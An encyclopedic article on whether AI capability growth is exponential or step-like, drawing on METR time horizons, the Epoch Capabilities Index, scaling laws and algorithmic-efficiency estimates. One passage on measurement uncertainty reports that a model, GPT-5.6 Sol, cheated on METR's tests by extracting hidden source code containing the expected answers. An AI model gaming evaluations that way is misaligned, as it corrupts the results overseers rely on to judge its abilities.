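# Whether AI progress is exponential or comes in mutation-like steps

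## What exponential and mutation-like growth mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do tasks that otherwise call for human intelligence, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. They have improved a great deal since the field began in the 1950s, but people still dispute which curve the improvement follows and what process produces it. Many describe the growth as exponential, meaning that ability multiplies by roughly the same factor every year. Others compare it with biological evolution, in which mutations appear without any plan and natural selection keeps the few that help. The two descriptions can both be true, because "exponential" describes a curve, while "mutation-like" can describe the steps that make up the curve or how people found them.

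### Growth curves and doubling times

Let A be any measure of how good a technology is, and let t be time in years. Under linear growth, A gains the same amount c every year, so A(t) = A₀ + ct, where A₀ is the starting value. A quantity that starts at 100 and gains 100 a year doubles in one year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Under exponential growth, A grows by the same factor g every year, so A(t) = A₀ × gᵗ and the doubling time stays constant. Mathematicians often write this curve as A₀ × e^(kt), with k = ln g, because its rate of increase is then k times its current level (dA/dt = kA).

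If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln g. A factor of 3 a year gives 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A doubling time of T months gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/T). Eight months gives a factor of 2.8 and four months gives 8, so halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. Two estimates that look close as doubling times can therefore differ widely as yearly factors. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by ten.

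Growth is super-exponential when the doubling time keeps getting shorter, so the line on a logarithmic axis bends upwards. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, starts from the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Growth is linear when p = 0, quadratic when p = ½, and exponential when p = 1. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if p = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three months, the third takes six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into one year. No physical quantity can do this, and the paper treats the infinite value as a sign that something outside the equation will take over first.

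A quantity's doubling time can keep shortening without the quantity becoming infinite at any date. The paper's example is dA/dt = A ln A, whose solution is a double exponential, an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. The doublings keep getting faster, but their total duration has no upper limit, so A stays finite at every date.

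Many technologies and populations follow an S-shaped curve instead. The standard formula is logistic, A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is a ceiling and t₀ is the date at which A reaches half of it. A grows at the rate kA(1 − A/L). When A is 1% of L, the term in brackets is 0.99, so the curve is almost exactly exponential. By the time A reaches half of L, its percentage growth rate has fallen by half. An exponential fitted only to the early part will therefore be nearly right until the curve bends. Multiplying several S-curves together can delay the bend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) contains a proof that a product of S-curves with midpoints evenly spaced in time grows exponentially at first, keeps growing at a falling rate as one component after another levels off, and flattens once the last has passed its midpoint.

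The idea that machine intelligence could feed its own growth goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the repetition explicit in *The Singularity*. If people built the machine, it can build one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument implies that each machine is better than the last, but it doesn't imply a particular growth curve because it doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long each machine takes to build. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress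 is at least exponential because each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. In his account, a single technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, so overall progress continues. He claimed that computing grows double-exponentially because spending on it also grows, which adds a second feedback.

### Step sizes

"Mutation-like progress" is not an established technical term, and its everyday use mixes a claim about the size of steps with a claim about how they arise. A century ago, "mutation" suggested leaps, because the botanist Hugo de Vries had used the name "mutation theory" for the view that new species appear suddenly. Modern biologists call any change in the genetic material a mutation, and many mutations have little or no effect. Someone who says AI advances by mutations may therefore mean rare large jumps or a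 long run of tiny changes.

Neither version rules out an exponential trend. Suppose one technology improves by a factor of 1.26 every year, making it about ten times as good after ten years. A second technology doesn't improve for six years, improves tenfold in the seventh, and then stays the same. An analyst who knows only the endpoints will report the same average growth for both, a factor of 1.26 a year, with a doubling time of three years. Yet after six years, the first technology has improved fourfold and the second hasn't improved at all. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) argue in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* that a long-run growth rate cannot distinguish repeated small gains from a similar total gain concentrated in a short interval.

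Even a year-by-year record needs a rule for what counts as a step. M'Hamdi and Jeong, who work with catalogues of electronic components, count an advance when the best available performance rises by more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is the same factor of 1.26. Under this rule, a technology that improves by a factor of 1.25 a year would show no advances, while one that improves by a factor of 1.27 a year would show an advance every year.

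Many small steps look smooth on a logarithmic axis because independent improvements usually multiply, so their logarithms add. In Kurzweil's example, a circuit technology, a better wiring method and a processor design each raise a computer's speed by their own factor. A hundred improvements of 0.23% in a year make up the factor of 1.26, and a few that fall short hardly change the total. If the logarithmic size of each improvement varies by as much as its own average, the total for a year with a hundred independent improvements varies by only about 10%, because the relative scatter shrinks with the square root of their number. With four improvements a year, the scatter is 50%, and the line looks like an uneven staircase.

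This smoothing produces exponential growth only while the number of improvements found each year and their typical size stay steady. If either rises, growth becomes super-exponential; if good ideas run out, it slows. The improvements may also not be independent. When two methods remove the same waste, their gains do not multiply, and the one that engineers adopt later may add almost nothing.

A jump is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, so whether a large step counts as a jump depends on how fast the technology was already improving. A tenfold gain is ten years of progress at once if performance had been growing by a factor of 1.26 a year. The same gain is only about two years of progress if performance had been tripling every year, which is a good result but hardly a break with the past.

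### Punctuated equilibrium

The staircase picture has a well-known source in the study of fossils, Eldredge and Gould's *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972). They set out to replace a view they called phyletic gradualism, which holds that a new species arises when a whole population changes slowly and evenly over most of its range, and that sudden breaks between fossil forms are gaps in an imperfect record. Eldredge and Gould argued that many of the breaks are real. They held that new species usually form in a small population cut off at the edge of the ancestral range. This population changes quickly while it adapts to local conditions, then may spread back into its ancestor's territory and stay much the same for the rest of its existence. Someone digging in that territory would find the old form in layer after layer, then abruptly the new one.

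A sudden break in the fossil record can therefore mark the arrival of a species that evolved elsewhere. The number of whorls in the shell of the Jurassic oyster *Gryphaea* was for decades a textbook example of slow change. Eldredge and Gould sided with later work that found that the oyster appeared abruptly and showed no progressive change in the layers studied. They also conceded that no one could choose between the two views from fossils alone, and that their own was as much a preconception as the one they attacked. They based their case for it on what biologists had learned about living species.

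This account doesn't require giant mutations, because ordinary selection in a small population is enough. Eldredge and Gould noted that belief in evolution by leaps, including de Vries's theory, had collapsed in the 1930s once geneticists joined genetics to Darwin's theory. "Rapid" here means rapid by geological standards. The explainer *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes gradualism about the mode of evolution from gradualism about its tempo, and cites the biologist Ernst Mayr for the view that gradualness and speed are independent. A change can pass through every intermediate stage and still look instantaneous to an observer who samples too rarely.

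Writers on technology have borrowed the term but apply it to different things. M'Hamdi and Jeong use it to mean that a measured performance limit stays still for a while and then moves in a concentrated advance. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five eras of AI since 1943, with long periods of stasis broken by rapid transitions that rearrange the competition between developers. The second kind of change can happen without the first, since one company can overtake another in a month when the best available performance barely moves.

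### Blind variation and directed design

The other meaning of "mutation-like" concerns how improvements come about. Variation is blind when whatever produces a change has no information about whether it will help. Genes mutate without regard to what the organism needs, and selection sorts the mutations afterwards. A programmer who tries two hundred random settings and keeps the best one is doing much the same. Design is directed when the designer has good reason to expect the gain beforehand, as when an engineer calculates that a shorter wire will make a circuit faster. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of evolution, but says its variety comes from human ingenuity rather than mutation. Most research falls between blind variation and directed design. A scientist whose hunches prove right one time in ten has some information about what will help, but far too little to calculate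 the answer.

Random search and careful design can each produce a sudden jump or steady growth of, say, 1% a month for years, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence about the process behind it. Learning about the process requires looking at how people made the improvements and how many attempts they discarded. From here on, mutation-like progress means progress by separate changes of any size, most of which people or programs try without knowing whether they will help and keep only if they do.

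### Models, training and computing power

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training, not written by engineers. A computer runs the model on examples, measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. A language model trains on text. At each position it computes how probable every possible next word is, and the error is large when the word that actually follows had a low probability.

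A model's architecture is the layout of its calculation. Before 2017, many language systems used the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. Each update can lose information from earlier words, and the computer must finish one word before starting the next. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. It compares each word directly with the others, and during training it processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

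Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the error falls as training compute, model size or data grow. A typical form is error = E + a / C^b, where C is training compute, a and b are fitted constants, and E is a floor that more compute cannot lower. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining error above the floor by 11%.

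Algorithmic progress means that better methods reach the same error with less computing. A method that needs a third of the operations has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. If training compute grew by a factor of 4 a year and methods improved by a factor of 3, effective compute would grow by a factor of 12 a year and double in a little over three months.

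A method's compute-equivalent gain can change with the amount of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) classifies the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer as scale-dependent in this way. If such a gain rises with scale, a single invention can look like steady progress, because its gain grows each year as developers use more training compute.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to test what a finished model can do. Most benchmarks have a highest possible score, so results must flatten as they approach it, even if the underlying ability is still growing. When training compute grows exponentially, the error over the floor in the scaling law above shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The same models' benchmark scores may follow an S-shaped curve.

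## What curve the measured abilities of AI follow

Researchers need measures with no maximum score to track AI progress over many years, and they mostly use two. The time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

### The time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can mark automatically. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times becomes the task's length. METR then runs an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it write and run code, six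 times on each task. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. Those values make β about 0.5, which is a very shallow curve. Taken literally, this curve would also give the model a 20% chance of success on a 200-hour task, although the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

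The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. Even among tasks as long as an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with new estimates for 14 models on a larger suite of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that release. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That update used a newer set of tasks.

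| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
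| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The doubling time depends on the starting year. In the January release it was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. These correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. A single exponential would have given roughly the same doubling time for each period. In the November update, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 10 a year. That is slower than the 89-day figure, but the tasks have changed, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

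Changing the tasks changes the measured trend even when the models stay the same. When METR moved from its first task suite to its second, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to Faisal, most human completion times in the November suite are also estimates.

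Horizons are hardest to measure for the strongest models, because an estimate needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task suite as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours measured with it are unreliable. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, which is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Cheating adds further uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited the test, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

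Even so, the horizon has grown faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached half that median within weeks. If the new suite is comparable to the old one, GPT-6 Astra's result of a work week, or about 40 hours, had reached the upper figure by November.

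### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI builds its index from 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count. The statistical idea comes from exam design, where a pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions have to be estimated together. Epoch AI describes one version in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for an index of mathematical ability. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

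P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results at once. If a question has a = 1 and b = 0, a model of ability 0 answers it correctly half the time, a model of ability 1 does so 73% of the time, and a model of ability 2 does so 88% of the time. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It can keep rising after an old benchmark has filled up, because harder ones still separate the newer models.

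The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5 is 20 points higher, but calling it 15% better would be meaningless. An ECI score therefore has no meaningful doubling time, and its trend is given in points per year. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

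### How the scale decides the shape

The two measures can be converted into each other, roughly. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. If E is the ECI score, then

horizon = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

where h₀ is the horizon of a model that scores E₀. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months, and grows sevenfold in a year. The same models then make a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in hours. People who call AI progress linear and people who call it exponential may be looking at the same results, so the word "exponential" means little until someone names the measure.

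Neither scale is the natural one. Hours of human work are easy to picture, but going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task may not be the same advance as going from a one-month task to a two-month task. ECI points are equal steps in the sense that, in the fitted formula, each one multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor.

A third scale gives a different curve. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published the prediction error of its models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any further training on tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and was much lower by GPT-6.2. On Lee's figures, the time horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz argues that nearly all of OpenAI's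 progress in those years came after pretraining, so the error did not reflect it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

Steady improvement can also look like a sudden leap when a scoring rule gives no credit for partial success. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and it passes only if every step is right. The pass rate is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 60%, the pass rate stays below 1%, but it reaches 11% when p is 80%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%.

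Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way tests are scored can make gradual progress look abrupt. Many researchers believed at the time that abilities such as arithmetic appeared abruptly once models reached a certain size. When the three rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the abrupt rise became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly sudden abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which accepted only an exact match.

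The scoring method didn't explain every leap. Du and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models do no better than guessing on some tasks until their pretraining error falls below a threshold, even under gradual scoring. A leap in the pass rate can also matter in practice whatever its cause, because a program with one broken step in ten may be useless.

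The time horizon reduces this problem by pooling tasks of many lengths, which models become able to do at different times. In a simple version of the theory, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Halving that chance would double the horizon, so if the chance fell at a steady percentage rate, the horizon would grow exponentially. But such an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and by Todd's figures, Opus 4.6's is a fourteenth. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for the model than others of the same length, which also fits GPT-5 always passing some tasks and always failing others.

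### Epoch's test of eight curves

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight possible growth curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the index of mathematical ability, and an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem and no outside tools. In the equations for the curves, y is the measure and t is time in years.

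| Curve | Formula for y | Meaning when y is the logarithm of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Exponential growth with one doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, for reasoning and other models | Two exponentials, possibly with a step between them |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | Exponential growth whose doubling time may change once |
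| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | A doubling time that shortens ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A doubling time that keeps shortening |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A doubling time that shortens at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite horizon at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch judged each curve by its forecasts. For the time horizon, Epoch first fitted the curves using only models up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one more observation, refitted every curve, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the typical size of the error over the six months after each cut-off. To check that the results didn't depend on which models it counted, Epoch prepared the data in four ways, for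 example by using only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases of three companies. The broad conclusions held in all four.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best forecasts came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models, rather than a single line to all of them. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Companies train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the correct ones. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. For the time horizon, this means a one-off gain followed by exponential growth with a much shorter doubling time.

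Epoch warns that the split doesn't isolate a single cause, because companies increased both their use of reinforcement learning and the amount of computing models do per answer over the same few months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen good arguments that bigger reinforcement-learning runs would take the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. He found no very large jumps that year, though the doubling time was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

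WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained models for the benchmark's unusual restrictions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of slope. The three measures that did accelerate draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence of a faster trend in those subjects, but much weaker evidence about AI in general.

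Epoch's comparison also doesn't identify the growth law, because on each of the three measures several curves that bend upwards forecast almost as well as the two straight lines. Epoch counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of trials that left out a little of the data, a method it describes as approximate and not a formal test. The rival curves nearly coincide over the two or three years of data and separate afterwards. The two lines imply a constant doubling time from now on, while the hyperbola implies an infinite horizon at a fixed date. Earlier, METR had found that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because progress showed no sign yet of slowing, and small changes in the early data would greatly shift the estimated ceiling.

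The theoretical arguments are inconclusive. Todd reports a common view that the horizon should eventually grow super-exponentially, because the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks should also be enough for one of several months. A reader of his essay objected that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a project that lasts years.

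### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Todd calculated that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On Epoch's index, outside estimates of about 161 put it close to the existing trend. Todd thought the two indices might weight programming differently, but another reader pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's scores. The outside estimate had only converted them to Epoch's scale to allow comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. This resolves much of the contradiction, because Anthropic had been behind, and a company that catches up quickly departs from its own trend without moving the best available performance far from the overall trend.

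One data point can't establish a new slope. When Anthropic fitted a line with a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year before the break to 28.8 after it. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the slope after the break to 67.4.

Todd proposed a useful test. From Anthropic's scores, he expected Mythos to have a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and six hours at 80%. METR's tasks could not measure the 50% horizon, but Naam gives the 80% horizon as four hours on METR's chart. That is less than Todd predicted but four times his figure for Opus 4.6, so the gain on programming tasks was probably real. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to the alarm that followed METR's result. He argued that a 50% pass mark is a poor measure of reliability and that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools around the model, such as code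 interpreters and automatic checks.

Todd favoured two explanations: chance, which included Anthropic catching up, and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger, and a company can't repeat that increase every two months. He also considered whether the model had learned general skills for long tasks, or whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, though Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers. The next public model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend, as one would expect after a one-off gain.

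Later evidence made a lasting change of slope more likely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are still consistent with a single step at Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR also examined, are not, because they lie on a steeper line. Mythos now looks like an early point on a faster trend at one company, perhaps lifted a little further by its size. It was never a jump of many years, because a model that makes six months of progress in two months is four months ahead of the earlier trend.

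### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer must be able to score the result, the agent doesn't deal with anyone else, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also considers METR's sample of human testers far too small and biased towards its own circle. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when evaluators judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

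OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks that the company's researchers gave them. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

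Naam used such data to argue that the benchmarks are misleading. He estimated the 80% horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. For the OpenAI estimate, he raised the company's own figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. With each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's logistic curve through the two October rates gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which agrees with Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The agreement may be partly luck, because 16 minutes is far shorter than any task in either group.

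Naam's benchmark horizons are also estimates. His ratios imply about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which he derived from ECI scores, and a five-point error in a score would halve or double the horizon. The human times also differ, because METR's testers come to a task like new employees, while a company's researchers already know the project. Naam cites estimates that an expert may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times, some of which would be expected from messier work.

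A constant 33-fold gap would only delay each ability by five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied. The same rough calculation for March gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. By October the 80% horizon had grown by only about 30%, while the 50% horizon had more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months. If those figures are roughly right, agents became much better at attempting long tasks but only a little more dependable on short ones. Naam's conclusion would then hold for work that has to be reliable, but not for work where people can tolerate failure half the time.

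OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegated to agents as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate progress, and if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents, the rates would overstate it. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show growth.

METR tried to cover less tidy work in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline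 above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind, and their grades are too coarse, to fit a growth curve yet.

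## How fast algorithms reduce the computing power needed

Researchers measure the rate of algorithmic progress either by finding later models that match earlier ones with less training compute, or by fitting one equation to data from many models. Most of the recent central estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 20 a year, but the uncertainty intervals around them are far wider.

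### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed ability

The direct method is to choose a fixed level of ability, such as a benchmark score, and plot the training compute of the first model to reach it, then of each later model that reaches it with less compute than any before. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the slope of a line through these points gives the yearly rate of improvement. If the lowest compute needed falls from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ in two years, it falls by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10) each year.

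Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied this method to image recognition in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a leading network of 2012, as the fixed level. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to reach that level had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The requirement therefore halved every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI objects that the result depends on the level chosen. Early methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so later inventions seem to have saved little. An early method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard level, so later inventions then seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

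Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, ran the same kind of analysis on language models from 2023 to 2025. He measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took compute estimates from Epoch. He set a threshold at every five points on the index and drew a separate line for each. The compute needed for a score of 20 fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, and for a score of 30 by a factor of 17. At 45 the factor was 30,000, and at 50 it was 2.1, based on only two models released five weeks apart. The median slope was a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented thresholds was 57, which is the source of the "60×" in the title.

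The absurd figure at 45 shows how the method can fail. xAI's Grok 3 reached that level in February 2025, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because one company had used its compute better than another, not because AI had become ten times more efficient in a week. One reader argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which many people consider wasteful, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable, because its results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter.

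Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, needed about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so running it takes more compute, which offsets some of the saving in training.

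Scher measured catch-up, or how little compute others need to reproduce an ability that already exists. Unlike the first developer, they know that the ability is possible and can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Neither advantage helps a company trying to build the most capable model yet. After weighing other studies, Scher estimated that the compute needed for catch-up falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Scher and his critic disagreed less than their argument suggested. For one fixed score on the index, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in compute over the following year and the critic a 13-fold fall.

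### Adding time to a scaling law

The statistical method doesn't need two models of equal ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a scaling law and added terms that shrink the error as the years pass:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−g(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−h(Y − Y₀))

L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly the error falls as N and D grow, while A and B set the size of the two error terms. E is the error floor. Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two terms. (The paper writes them as α and β with the subscript "year".)

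Better methods have the same effect in this equation as more parameters or more text. After Y − Y₀ years, a model trained on D words does as well as an older one trained on D × e^((h/β)(Y − Y₀)) words. This "effective data" doubles every (β/h) × ln 2 years, and effective parameters double every (α/g) × ln 2 years. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations, the two growth rates add up:

1/T = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

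where each T is a doubling time. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted the equation to results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They had the necessary details for about 231 models, and used at most three from any one paper. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, they set E to zero because they couldn't estimate it precisely from the data. By this estimate, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). In the NeurIPS conference version of the paper, they gave a 90% interval of about 2 to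 22 months, or yearly factors from 64 down to 1.5.

### Estimates for newer models

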